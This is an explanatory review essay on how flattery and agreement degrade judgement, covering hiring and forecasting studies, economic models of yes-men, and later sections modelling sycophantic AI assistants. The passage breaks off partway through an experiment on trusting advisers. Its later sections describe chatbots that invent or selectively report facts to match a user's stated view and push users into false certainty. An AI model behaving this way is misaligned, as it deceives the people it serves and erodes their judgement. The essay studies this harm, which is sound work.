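# Flattery, dissent and the quality of advice: how judgement suffers without honest feedback

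## What feedback does for judgement, and what replaces it when it is missing

Psychologists, economists and organisational researchers have long studied how people's judgement changes when those around them agree too readily. This research covers subordinates who keep quiet, boards that defer to a chief executive, committees that appoint a critic and, in recent years, AI assistants that side with the user. The shared worry is that someone who hears only agreement loses one way of finding out that they are wrong. How serious that loss is depends on what other ways they have.

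A cook, for example, wants to leave her job and open a lunch restaurant on a side street. She shows the menu and budget to her husband, two friends and her old employer, and they all like the plan. One friend calls it the best idea she has had in years. She signs a five-year lease before anyone has counted the people who walk past at noon on a weekday or asked what happens to the budget if only half the expected customers come.

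The cook has no outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards what the right answer was or how the decision turned out. She cannot have it yet, since the restaurant does not exist. She also has no criticism, though she could have had it the same week. Either can be missing without the other. A chess player who trains alone against a computer learns from every lost game without anyone's criticism, while a historian writing on the fall of Rome gets plenty of criticism but will never see an outcome. The historian, and the cook before she signs, have to rely on criticism instead of results. Criticism is an uneven substitute, because critics can be wrong and some ways of giving feedback lower performance.

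The decision-maker is the person who must choose or estimate. The adviser is the person or system that gives an opinion on that choice or estimate. Flattery is praise that exceeds what the speaker believes or what the facts warrant, so the cook's friend may have flattered her sincerely. Opinion conformity is voicing agreement with someone's view to please them, whatever the speaker thinks. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with or praise of the person addressed, at the expense of accuracy. It requires no particular motive, so the word can apply to AI systems without any claim about what they want. Dissent is voiced disagreement, and it is authentic when the speaker holds the dissenting view. Plain agreement is none of these things. The old employer may have gone through the budget line by line and found it sound, but the cook can't tell from his yes whether he did that or was only being polite.

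### How confidence survives without validity

Results do not reliably correct the errors that friends leave unmentioned. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, decision researchers at the University of Chicago, gave the standard explanation in 1978, when they asked how people come to trust their own judgement, and go on trusting it, when it predicts little or nothing. *Behavioral Decision Theory*, their later review of the field (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), summarised the argument. A person acts on a judgement and then uses the outcome to decide whether the judgement was good. But a negative judgement usually leads to no action, and so to no outcome that anyone can observe. The outcomes that can be observed also depend on how common success is in any case (the base rate), how many candidates the person accepts (the selection ratio), and how being accepted affects the candidates' chances. A person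 can therefore get good results "in spite of, rather than because of" any skill at judging.

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, 80 of whom would succeed if hired, and hires the 50 who score best on a test. The scores have no connection with how well anyone would do the job, so the test in effect picks half the applicants at random, and about 40 of the 50 hires succeed. The employer sees a success rate of about 80% and concludes that the test works. About 40 of the 50 rejected applicants would have succeeded too, but the employer doesn't find this out because they work elsewhere.

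| Quality of the test | Hires who succeed | Rejected applicants who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Worthless | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Worst possible (selects everyone who will fail) | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Even a test that picked out every unsuitable applicant and recommended hiring them would leave the employer with more successes than failures. What measures the value of the test is the difference between the success rate among hires, *h*, and the rate that the rejected would have had, *r*. The employer observes only *h*. If *b* is the success rate among all applicants and *s* the share hired, simple algebra gives

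*h* − *r* = (*h* − *b*) / (1 − *s*).

Here *h* and *b* are both 0.8, so the difference is zero. The employer is missing only *b*, and can't learn it by hiring more people with the same test, however many they hire. More hires would only make the 80% look more certain.

What happens after hiring can make the test look even better. If good training rescues five of the ten hires who would otherwise have failed, 45 of the 50 succeed, and the employer credits the test. The illusion depends on the base rate, however. If only 20 of the 100 applicants had been capable of the job, the same test would have produced about ten successes and 40 failures, and the employer would presumably have dropped it within a year. Einhorn and Hogarth put these factors into a formal model and found that people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. The model does not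 show how many real employers work under those conditions.

The employer could discover the error in two ways. One is to hire ten of the rejected applicants and watch about eight of them do well, but few firms would pay for that experiment. The other is for somebody in the office to ask what became of the people who failed the test. Asking requires no new hires or data, and it shows how criticism can expose an error that experience hides. People seldom ask themselves this question. Einhorn and Hogarth connect the neglect of unseen cases with a general failure to look for evidence against one's own view, and they ask how many people read newspapers opposed to their politics. They also doubt that people will seek out experts when the stakes are high, because people would first have to recognise their own ignorance. An employer whose hires succeed 80% of the time has no reason to suspect a problem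 with the test.

### Kind and wicked settings

Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, later generalised the point by distinguishing "kind" learning environments, where people receive accurate and timely feedback on their judgements, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, illustrate misleading feedback with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. A New York physician of the early twentieth century was famous for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his hands carried the disease from one to the next. When the patients fell ill, each case seemed to confirm his skill as a diagnostician.

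Hogarth and colleagues distinguish kind from wicked environments by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they later apply the lesson. In a kind environment the two match, apart from random error. In a wicked one they differ systematically. Two of their examples come from hiring, where the results of low scorers are missing, or the hires did well because the firm gave them excellent mentors. A kind environment with a lot of random noise can still leave a person predicting worse than some wicked environments do, but noise tends to average out as cases accumulate, while a systematic mismatch may not. Insincere praise fits this scheme reasonably well. The cook hears it promptly, but it reflects her friends' manners, and she takes it as evidence about her restaurant.

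Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's comparison of meteorologists with emergency-room physicians. Forecasters find out by evening whether it rained, while physicians must decide fast and then send the patient home or to a ward, often without hearing more. If Hogarth is right about feedback, forecasters should be better calibrated than doctors, meaning that their confidence should match their accuracy more closely. Of the claims a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence, 80% are true.

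Weather forecasters do fairly well on this measure. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, later found a more mixed record when they compared 14 months of forecasts from the broadcaster's website with the rainfall recorded near 42 American locations. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were reliable, but low ones were not. The site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and rain fell on only 5.5% of those occasions. Daily feedback had evidently not removed the error. Bickel and Kim suggest that the forecasters' software may have caused it, since forecasters changed the verbal forecast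 (to "isolated thunder", say) and an algorithm then set the percentage. Calibration was much worse for forecasts more than six days ahead, where human forecasters rarely intervened.

Doctors' estimates look far worse. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American primary-care practitioners short descriptions of patients and asked how likely a disease was. For a feverish smoker with a productive cough, the median estimate of pneumonia was 80%, while the published evidence supported 25–42%. After a negative chest X-ray, the median was still 50%, while the evidence supported 10–19%, and 401 of the 553 would still have prescribed antibiotics. More experienced doctors were not consistently more accurate. Fully trained physicians were slightly further off than residents on pneumonia (85% compared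 with 80%) but closer on breast cancer (2% compared with 5%, where the evidence gave 0.2–0.3%).

Other surveys also found overestimates, but of different sizes. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found a median estimate of 10% for the probability of breast cancer before testing, while the evidence-based figure was 0.2%. In *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, which had 133 respondents and a response rate of only 26%, the median baseline estimate was 20%, close to the evidence-based figure of 16%.

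The contrast between forecasters and doctors does not show that feedback caused the difference. Bickel and Kim compared real forecasts with real rain, whereas Morgan and colleagues compared answers about invented patients with an expert panel's reading of the literature, and did not test feedback as a cause. The hiring example suggests a possible mechanism, since a patient who never had pneumonia may take antibiotics, get better and look like a successful treatment. But Morgan and colleagues call the reason for the errors unclear and report signs that practitioners often do not think in probabilities at all. One of their questions concerned a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but also gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. The median respondent put the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease at 95%, when the right answer is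 2%. This is an arithmetic error, which better feedback about former patients would not obviously correct.

### Three ways in which judgement can get worse

Suppose the cook's friends have harmed her judgement. She could become less accurate, overestimating the number of customers or picking the worse of two sites. She could become more confident than her accuracy justifies, so that her estimate is no worse than before but she is surer of it and borrows accordingly. Or she could fail to change course. After eight months of half-empty tables, she may know quite well how many lunches she sells and still take out a second loan. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, which means persisting with or adding to a failing course of action.

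These harms don't always occur together, and studies often measure only one of them. Confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp had people read a case study in stages. The more they read, the wider the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. The same book reports experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. In one, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia and got 53% right, little better than chance. Across the series, people were 65–70% confident when they were right about half the time. Agreement from others could plausibly widen such a gap, since people tend to take it as a sign of accuracy. An experiment that scored only right and wrong answers would then not detect the harm.

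Good calibration does not guarantee useful judgement. Rain fell in about 21% of the periods that Bickel and Kim examined. A forecaster who gave a 21% chance of rain for every period would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

Overconfidence is hard to measure. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that answers people gave with complete certainty were wrong about 20% of the time, and that people would bet money on them. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, objected that researchers had read too much into data of this kind. Someone who reports 100% confidence cannot be underconfident, so any wrong answer at that level counts as overconfidence. Reports of confidence also contain random error, and many of the highest ones will have been pushed up by chance. This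 objection weakens the claim that people are generally overconfident much more than it weakens a comparison between two groups who answer the same questions on the same scale, one after hearing praise and the other after hearing criticism.

Persistence is even harder to score. Some restaurants fill up in their second year, so a cook who keeps a struggling one open may be right to. To call that decision escalation, a researcher has to show that closing was the better choice given what the cook knew at the time, and an eventual bankruptcy is not enough to show this.

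### Kinds of evidence

Formal models, such as Einhorn and Hogarth's, derive consequences from stated assumptions. They can show that something is possible and under what conditions, but not how often it happens. Laboratory experimenters know the right answer and randomly assign participants to hear praise or criticism, so they can attribute a difference in judgement to that feedback. But participants typically stay for about an hour and lose little by being wrong.

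Field studies of executives and employees have real stakes and long horizons, but nobody assigns flatterers to chief executives at random. If flattered executives run worse firms, the flattery may be the cause, or executives who were already bad at the job may attract and reward flatterers. Historical cases provide a record of who knew what, who spoke and who kept quiet, which neither laboratories nor statistics can provide. But like the employer's evidence, they are a selected sample, because historians and commissions of inquiry study disasters, and a warning that a manager ignored before a successful project leaves little trace. Hogarth and colleagues describe the opposite selection, in which journalists look for the causes of success by studying only successful businesses.

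A researcher can ask an AI assistant the same question a thousand times, changing only the opinion the user states, with no memory of earlier attempts affecting the answers. This is impossible with a human adviser. The results measure how the stated opinion affects the assistant's answers, but finding out whether people who consult the assistant go on to judge worse requires experiments on those people.

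## Models of why advisers agree and how agreement misleads

An adviser may agree with a decision-maker too often because of how she pays him, even if he is neither timid nor fond of her. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, derived this for firms that use subjective evaluation. The root cause is a lack of outcome feedback, which leaves a supervisor to rate an employee by her own impression.

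### Pay that rewards agreement

*Why Yes Men*, by the economist Robin Hanson, models a boss who needs to estimate some number X, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can get a noisy signal about X, and the harder he works, the less noisy it is. The boss has her own estimate, which is noisier still. Nobody will ever learn X, so she can only pay the employee for coming close to her own estimate. This rewards effort because both estimates vary around the same X, so a careful signal will on average be closer to hers than a careless one. The scheme fails when the employee can find out something about her opinion, because he can then earn money by spending time on that without telling her anything new.

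Suppose the regional manager of a restaurant chain wants to know how many lunches a day a new site would sell. Her employee counts passers-by and gets an estimate with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 15 lunches. Her own guess has a typical error of 20, and neither has any other information. She cuts his bonus in proportion to the square of the gap between his report and her guess. If he doesn't know her guess, he does best to report his estimate honestly, and the squared gap averages 15² + 20² = 625. A more accurate count would reduce that average, so he has a reason to count carefully.

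Then he overhears some remarks that reveal her guess, give or take 25 lunches. His count also predicts her guess to within 25 (the square root of 625), so the two clues are equally good and he does best to report their midpoint. If the count gives 60 and the remarks suggest 100, he reports 80. This policy halves the average squared gap. It also changes how he should spend his time. A small reduction in the squared error of his count now helps him only a quarter as much as before, and the same reduction in the squared error of his reading of the boss helps him equally.

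Suppose her guess really is 100. If he had honestly reported 60, she would have weighted the two estimates by their reliability (0.64 for his, 0.36 for hers) and settled on about 74. Because he reports 80, she settles on about 87. Knowing exactly how he shades his reports would not help her, because to undo the shading she would also need to know what he thought her opinion was. Once she allows for that uncertainty, her best estimate is still about 87. Over many such sites, her typical error would be 12 lunches with honest reports, 16.5 with shaded ones and 20 with no employee at all. A yes-man is therefore worse than an honest adviser but better than none, even when his employer knows how he shades his reports.

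Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to avoid incentive contracts in order to keep their employees honest. A flat salary removes the worker's reasons both to shade the report and to count carefully. The loss arises even when workers don't mind risk, although economists usually explain weak incentives by workers' aversion to risk. Prendergast also expects the desire to conform to make decisions more centralised. In the example, the weight of the manager's own guess in her final estimate rises from 36% to 68%, which gives some idea why.

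Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, objected that the conflict between effort and honesty comes from the kind of contract Prendergast considered. Under the best possible contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both exerts effort and reports truthfully, and the firm loses nothing. The simple pay schemes that create the conflict may still be the ones firms use.

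Hanson objects that bosses with yes-men typically make their opinions plain, whereas the model implies that they should hide them for as long as possible. In the model, a boss who reveals her estimate before the employee starts work leaves him no incentive to do it, because he can just repeat her estimate. Hanson suggests that bosses reveal their opinions because they answer to bosses of their own, who would think poorly of a manager whose subordinates disagreed with her. He offers this as a conjecture, without a formal model or data.

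A manager can gain by hiding what she knows even when the truth will come out. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models a manager whose project goes ahead only if her final estimate is close enough to the true value, as when a drug firm has to pass clinical trials. The worker benefits if the project goes ahead, so he has no reason to flatter anyone. But if the manager tells him what she already knows, his own research matters less to the outcome and he may do less of it. Her information can also keep him from searching in the wrong places, but when that benefit is small, she may do better to pretend that she knows nothing.

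Yes-men also appear in a model where the manager announces her opinion at the start. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, assume that a manager tends to prefer workers who agree with her and inflates her reports of their performance to the firm. The worker hears her opinion, *m*, and has his own, *w*. He then states a weighted average of the two:

stated opinion = (*k* × *m* + (1 + *c*) × *w*) / (*k* + 1 + *c*).

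Here *c* is the cost of the effort the worker puts into his job. The term *k* grows as the manager's report has more influence on his pay, and shrinks as the firm penalises her more heavily for bias. If *k* and *c* are both 1, a worker whose private view is 0.2 on some scale and whose manager's view is 0.8 will say 0.4. The prospect of pleasing her also makes him work less. But opinion conformity can raise the firm's profit where pay depends strongly enough on the performance reports. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that monitoring supervisors directly to check their ratings can itself create yes-men.

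Many employees work for a promotion instead of a bonus. Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, studied a contest in which employees gather private information, make an investment decision and compete for a better-paid post. When a supervisor's initial opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards, the competition can push employees towards decisions that agree too much with her preconceptions. They have less reason to conform if she will soon see how the investments turned out. Remedies include having a committee judge the employees, so that no single supervisor's opinion counts for much, giving the contestants similar tasks, and raising the prize, which is the opposite of Prendergast's advice to weaken incentives. How strongly a firm should reward its advisers therefore depends on whether it pays them for being close to one person's estimate or for beating a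 colleague.

### Agreeing in order to look competent

An independent consultant has no boss, but he wants clients to come back. Economists model this incentive as reputational cheap talk, where "cheap talk" means statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener can't check. The theory predicts that experts will tell clients what the clients already think likely, because agreeing makes the experts look competent.

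*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) gives a version simple enough to work by hand. A client has to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of seven green balls and three blue ones. Her prior for green, the probability she gives it before hearing any advice, is 0.7. Her adviser is equally likely to be perfect or defective. A perfect adviser always names the right colour, while a defective one is right half the time, as if he had tossed a coin.

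A perfect adviser will say "green" whenever the ball is green, which is 70% of the time. A defective one will say "green" 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that an adviser who said "green" is perfect is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58.

A perfect adviser says "blue" 30% of the time and a defective one 50%, so after "blue" the chance is

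(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.38.

The client has not seen the ball in either case. She thinks better of the first adviser only because he said what she expected, and she is right to do so. With six green balls instead of seven, the figures would be closer, at 0.55 and 0.44, and with five of each colour she would learn nothing about the adviser from his advice.

After hearing the unexpected answer, "blue", the client should raise her estimate of the chance of blue from 0.3 to 0.56 and change her guess. But she should not hire this adviser again, because someone with a 0.38 chance of being perfect is right about 69% of the time, and she can do slightly better by always guessing green. An adviser who sees a blue ball and wants another commission therefore has a reason to say "green". If every adviser does this, the client learns nothing about the ball from hearing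 "green".

Outcome feedback would change the incentive. If the client sees the ball before deciding whether to hire the adviser again, an adviser who was right has a 0.67 chance of being perfect, whichever colour he named, and one who was wrong is certainly defective. A perfect adviser who said "green" about a blue ball would then look defective. The 0.58 and 0.38 also depend on the client believing that advisers report what they see. A client who expected them all to say "green" would learn nothing from hearing it. The theory also assumes that clients work out an adviser's quality in this way, but in their own laboratory test Bregolin and colleagues found that demand for further advice did not depend on that quality.

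### Why an adviser with a different opinion works harder

If advisers drift towards agreement, a decision-maker might choose one who disagrees with her from the outset. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, asked what she would gain if the dissenter were no cleverer or better informed than anyone else. In their model, both people want the decision to be as close as possible to the truth, and both measure the loss from an error by its square. They differ only in their prior beliefs, and each knows the other's. The adviser can put effort into finding evidence. He can withhold what he finds, but he can't fake it.

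The cook from the previous section, for instance, expects to sell 80 lunches a day. Suppose that she and her adviser both think their own estimates are accurate to within about 20 lunches, and that a trial week at a market stall would give an equally accurate estimate. After seeing the result, the cook should move her estimate halfway towards it. An adviser who also expects 80 lunches thinks the trial would cut her expected squared error from 400 to 200. By the estimate of an adviser who expects 40, her plan for 80 has an expected squared error of 400 + 40² = 2,000. He expects the trial to show about 40 lunches and bring her down to about 60, which would leave an error of 200 + 20² = 600. He therefore expects the trial to reduce her error by 1,400, while the like-minded adviser expects a reduction of only 200, so he will go to more trouble to run it. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion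 motive.

The drawback is that the sceptical adviser may hide a good result. Suppose the stall sells at a rate of 100 lunches a day in the trial. If the cook were told, she would plan for 90. The adviser now believes in 70, the midpoint between his original estimate of 40 and the trial result, so he would rather she stayed near 80. He therefore tells her that he found nothing. A like-minded adviser would have told her the result, because they would draw the same conclusion from any evidence.

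A cook who understands this will suspect that the sceptic is hiding good news when he returns without evidence. She will then plan for somewhat more than 80, which he wants to avoid. Che and Kartik describe this reaction as a rational form of prejudice. It gives the adviser a second reason to look for evidence, because only hard evidence will keep her from discounting him.

The more an adviser disagrees with the decision-maker, the harder he works and the more he conceals. When the disagreement is very small, he hides almost nothing, but his motive to persuade her is already large by comparison. Che and Kartik therefore conclude that a decision-maker who can choose among advisers of every opinion should pick one who disagrees with her at least a little. If effort did not matter, she would do best with someone like-minded. They also find that she should be wary of letting the adviser make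 the decision himself, because he would then have nobody to persuade.

These benefits come from real disagreement about the facts. An adviser who shares the cook's expectations but wants a smaller restaurant has no reason to expect evidence to change her mind. A slight difference in what they want may not benefit her at all. The persuasion motive would not apply to a devil's advocate (someone assigned to argue against a proposal whatever they believe) who privately thinks the proposal is right. The model also assumes that advisers cannot forge evidence and that their pay does not depend on what they find. Disagreement would be much more dangerous if an adviser could invent figures.

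### What a yes is worth

The manager, the client and the cook in these models all know roughly how their advisers decide what to say, so they lose information but don't become surer than they should be. The worst errors arise when the recipient misjudges how easily her adviser agrees.

Suppose that an adviser always says yes to a good plan and says yes to a bad plan with probability *s*. A strict critic has a low *s*, and a flatterer has a high one. If good and bad plans are equally common, the chance that a plan is good after one yes is

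0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × *s*) = 1 / (1 + *s*).

The probability that an approved plan is good is 0.91 when *s* is 0.1 and 0.53 when *s* is 0.9. The flatterer's approval is therefore almost no evidence that a plan is good. A decision-maker who knows this will stay close to her prior of 0.5 and look for evidence elsewhere. If she mistakes the flatterer for a strict critic, she will be 91% sure of plans that are good 53% of the time.

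The problem gets worse when she asks more people. If three advisers judge independently and all say yes, the chance that the plan is good is 1 / (1 + *s*³).

| Advisers who say yes | What she believes, if she assumes *s* = 0.1 | The true chance, if *s* = 0.9 | Factor by which she overstates the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.526 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.552 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.578 | 729 |

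After one adviser says yes, she thinks the plan has a 9% chance of being bad, when the true figure is 47%. After three say yes, she thinks the chance is 0.1%, when the true figure is 42%. The two extra opinions have removed nearly all her doubt while barely improving the evidence. Consulting three people is normally a sensible precaution, but if she borrows money on the strength of those odds, she is taking a far bigger risk than she realises.

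The calculation for three advisers assumes that they don't copy each other. If two of them repeat what the first one said, three yeses are no stronger evidence than one, even when the first adviser is strict. A single no still proves that the plan is bad, because good plans never receive one in this simple model. This is true even of a no from the worst flatterer, who says it about only one bad plan in ten.

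The cook can't learn *s* from hearing yes, just as the employer with the worthless hiring test couldn't learn its value from successful hires. She would have to find out what her friends say about bad plans, perhaps by showing them one she already knows is bad. Suspecting flattery would also help. If she thought her three friends were equally likely to be all strict or all flatterers, three yeses would leave her 73% sure, which is still too high if they are flatterers but well below 99.9%.

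### Examples made to fit the user's view

People ask AI assistants for examples and evidence as well as verdicts. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model what happens when the assistant produces examples that fit whatever the user has just proposed. They assume the user reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule and has no wish to be proved right.

Let *p*(*h*) be the user's belief in hypothesis *h* before she asks. She states one hypothesis, *g*, and is more likely to state one that she believes more strongly: if she gives *g* a 70% chance, she states it with 70% probability. An unbiased assistant would ignore *g* and show her an example drawn from the real world. After many such examples her belief would settle on the truth, or on whichever of her hypotheses came closest to it. The sycophantic assistant draws its example *d* from the world as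 it would be if *g* were true, with probability *p*(*d*|*g*). The user doesn't know this and revises her belief in the ordinary way:

*p*(*h*|*d*) = *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / Σ *p*(*d*|*h*′) *p*(*h*′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis *h*′ that she considers possible.

Batista and Griffiths find the average belief of many such users afterwards by weighting this expression by the probability that example *d* turns up. That probability depends on which hypotheses the users state, and it equals Σ *p*(*d*|*g*) *p*(*g*) over all the hypotheses *g* that they might state. This is the same sum as in the denominator, with a different letter, so the two cancel, leaving *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*). Adding this up over all possible examples gives *p*(*h*), the belief the users started with, so as a group they have learned nothing.

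Each individual, however, feels that she has learned a great deal. Suppose that users want to know whether a site is busy or quiet, and initially give each possibility a probability of 0.5. Favourable reports make up 60% of all reports about busy sites and 40% of those about quiet ones. A user who says "busy" gets a favourable report with probability 0.6, which raises her belief that the site is busy to 0.6, and an unfavourable one with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 0.4. On average, her belief rises to 0.52. The same belief falls to 0.48 on average for a user who says "quiet", so the mean of the two is still 0.5. If each keeps to her view through 100 reports, a typical user who said "busy" will see 60 favourable reports and 40 unfavourable ones, which multiplies her odds that the site is busy by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A typical user who said "quiet" about the same site becomes equally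 certain that it is quiet.

Calibration therefore suffers, while accuracy stays the same. If 70% of users begin with the right hypothesis, about 70% will end with it, but nearly all users will be certain of theirs. Honest evidence would have made them more accurate as well as more certain. Batista and Griffiths also tested their prediction on people in a number-guessing game.

The derivation depends on the user believing that the examples come from the real world. If she knew that the assistant had built them to fit her hypothesis, each example would be equally likely whatever the truth was, and she would have no reason to change her mind. The derivation also assumes that the assistant follows the user every time. Real assistants do so only some of the time, and it remains unclear whether their honest answers would be enough to correct her.

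### Spirals of belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model in which the chatbot's sycophancy can vary. They wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One was an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. According to the transcripts, he and another user eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

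The simulated user must decide between two possibilities, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at even odds. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π it answers sycophantically, reporting whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The user then revises her belief. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π between 0 and 1. They counted how often the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic spiral.

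Such spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common once π reached 0.1, when the user assumed that the chatbot was impartial, and at π = 1 half the conversations ended in one. The chatbot would support the truth just as readily if the user voiced it, and it does not aim to deceive. To separate flattery from plain error, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random. It misled users too, but less often than the flattering one at every level above zero, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinion.

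Suppose a user in the model already believes the falsehood and voices it in every round. An impartial chatbot gives her supporting evidence in 40% of rounds, so she slowly returns to the truth. A sycophantic answer always supports her, so if a fraction π of answers are sycophantic, the overall share of supporting evidence is 0.4 + 0.6π. When π exceeds 1/6, this share is more than half, and the conversation tends to push her further from the truth.

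Forcing the chatbot to report only true facts reduces the problem, but it can still choose which of the two facts it has seen to report. At least one of them will support the false view 64% of the time, so the share of reported facts that support it is 0.4 + 0.24π, which passes one half at a π of about 0.42. In the simulations, Chandra and colleagues found fewer spirals with this factual chatbot, though still significantly more at π = 0.1 than with an impartial one. The user is misled because she takes selected facts for a random sample, as the employer in the hiring example did.

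In the last set of simulations, the user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its answers but not how often it does so (π). She starts with every value of π equally likely, then estimates both π and the answer to the question as the conversation proceeds. Spirals were much rarer than with an unaware user at every level of sycophancy. They were still significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but declined from 0.6 upwards because she quickly detected the flattery and stopped listening. The chatbot limited to true facts was more dangerous to this user than the one that could invent them. Chandra and colleagues suppose that selecting among true facts is harder to detect than invention.

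Chandra and colleagues correctly emphasise that even a perfectly rational and fully warned user remains vulnerable, but her risk is low. A user who starts at even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot behaves must, when she first reaches 99% confidence, be right at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. So if a claim is false, she can reach 99% confidence in it in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy that she thought equally likely. For the unaware user the figure rises to 50%. In this model, knowing about the bias removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues reply to this kind of point that even a tenth of a percent of a billion users is a million people.

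They also describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. People do reason worse than she does, but they have other sources, while she hears only from the chatbot. If the firm believer also came across one impartial fact from elsewhere in every round, her false belief would sustain itself only if π exceeded 1/3 for the chatbot that invents claims, or about 0.83 for the one that only selects them. Both thresholds are twice what they would be without the outside source.

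## Experiments on trusting advisers without learning who was right

A decision-maker who never learns how things turned out still has to decide which advisers to trust. According to the theory of reputational cheap talk, she will think better of those who tell her what she already expects. Psychologists study how people form opinions of advisers, mostly with a design called the judge-adviser system. A participant answers a question and says how confident she is. She then hears an adviser's opinion and can revise her answer.

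For numerical questions, researchers often measure the effect as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the cook expects 80 lunches a day, an adviser says 40 and she settles on 70, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored him, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted his figure. If the adviser also says 80, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. His agreement may still have made her much surer of her estimate, so research on agreement also needs a measure of confidence.

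### Agreement in place of outcome feedback

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) proposed that people without outcome feedback use their own answers to judge an adviser. In their experiments, two boxes of dots appeared on a screen for 0.16 seconds, and participants said which box held more. The program adjusted the difficulty until each participant was right about 70% of the time. Computer-controlled advisers, each with a photograph and a voice, took turns giving an opinion. Pescetelli and Yeung measured an adviser's influence by how much the participant's confidence changed after hearing the advice. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the other half received no feedback on individual answers.

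The first experiment had 46 participants and four advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the participant's. The more accurate advisers had more influence, even on participants who got no feedback, and there was no reliable difference between participants with and without feedback. Participants without feedback also rated the more accurate advisers as more competent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

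They could have worked this out from how often each adviser agreed with them. Suppose the participant is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreeing = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*).

A participant who is right 70% of the time will therefore agree with the better advisers on 62% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%. If she treated these figures as the advisers' accuracy, she would badly underestimate the better ones but still rank them correctly. A participant who was guessing would agree with every adviser half the time, so she couldn't tell which were better.

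She can do better by considering how sure she was of her own answer. If she is 95% sure and the adviser contradicts her, she can put the chance that he is right at 5%. If she is only 55% sure, she can put it at 45%, so the contradiction barely counts against him. Averaging these chances over many questions gives her a running estimate of his accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

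The method depends on the advisers' errors being independent of the decision-maker's. Suppose a decision-maker who is right 70% of the time has two advisers. One is infallible, so he contradicts her on the 30% of questions that she gets wrong. The other repeats whatever she says. His advice is useless, but he looks better than the infallible adviser because he never contradicts her. An adviser who relies on the same newspaper as she does or has the same bias causes a milder version of this error. The formula implies that an independent adviser cannot, in the long run, agree with her more often than she is right, so one who agrees 90% of the time must be echoing her or sharing her mistakes. But she can notice this only if she knows her own accuracy, which is hard to learn without outcome feedback.

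The second experiment, with another 46 participants, separated agreement from accuracy by having the program choose the advice after the participant answered. Two of the four advisers each agreed with about 79% of a participant's correct answers. When the participant was wrong, one of them agreed five times out of six and the other only once in six. The first was therefore right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time, while the second was right 80% of the time and agreed 60% of the time. The other two advisers were high on both measures or low on both.

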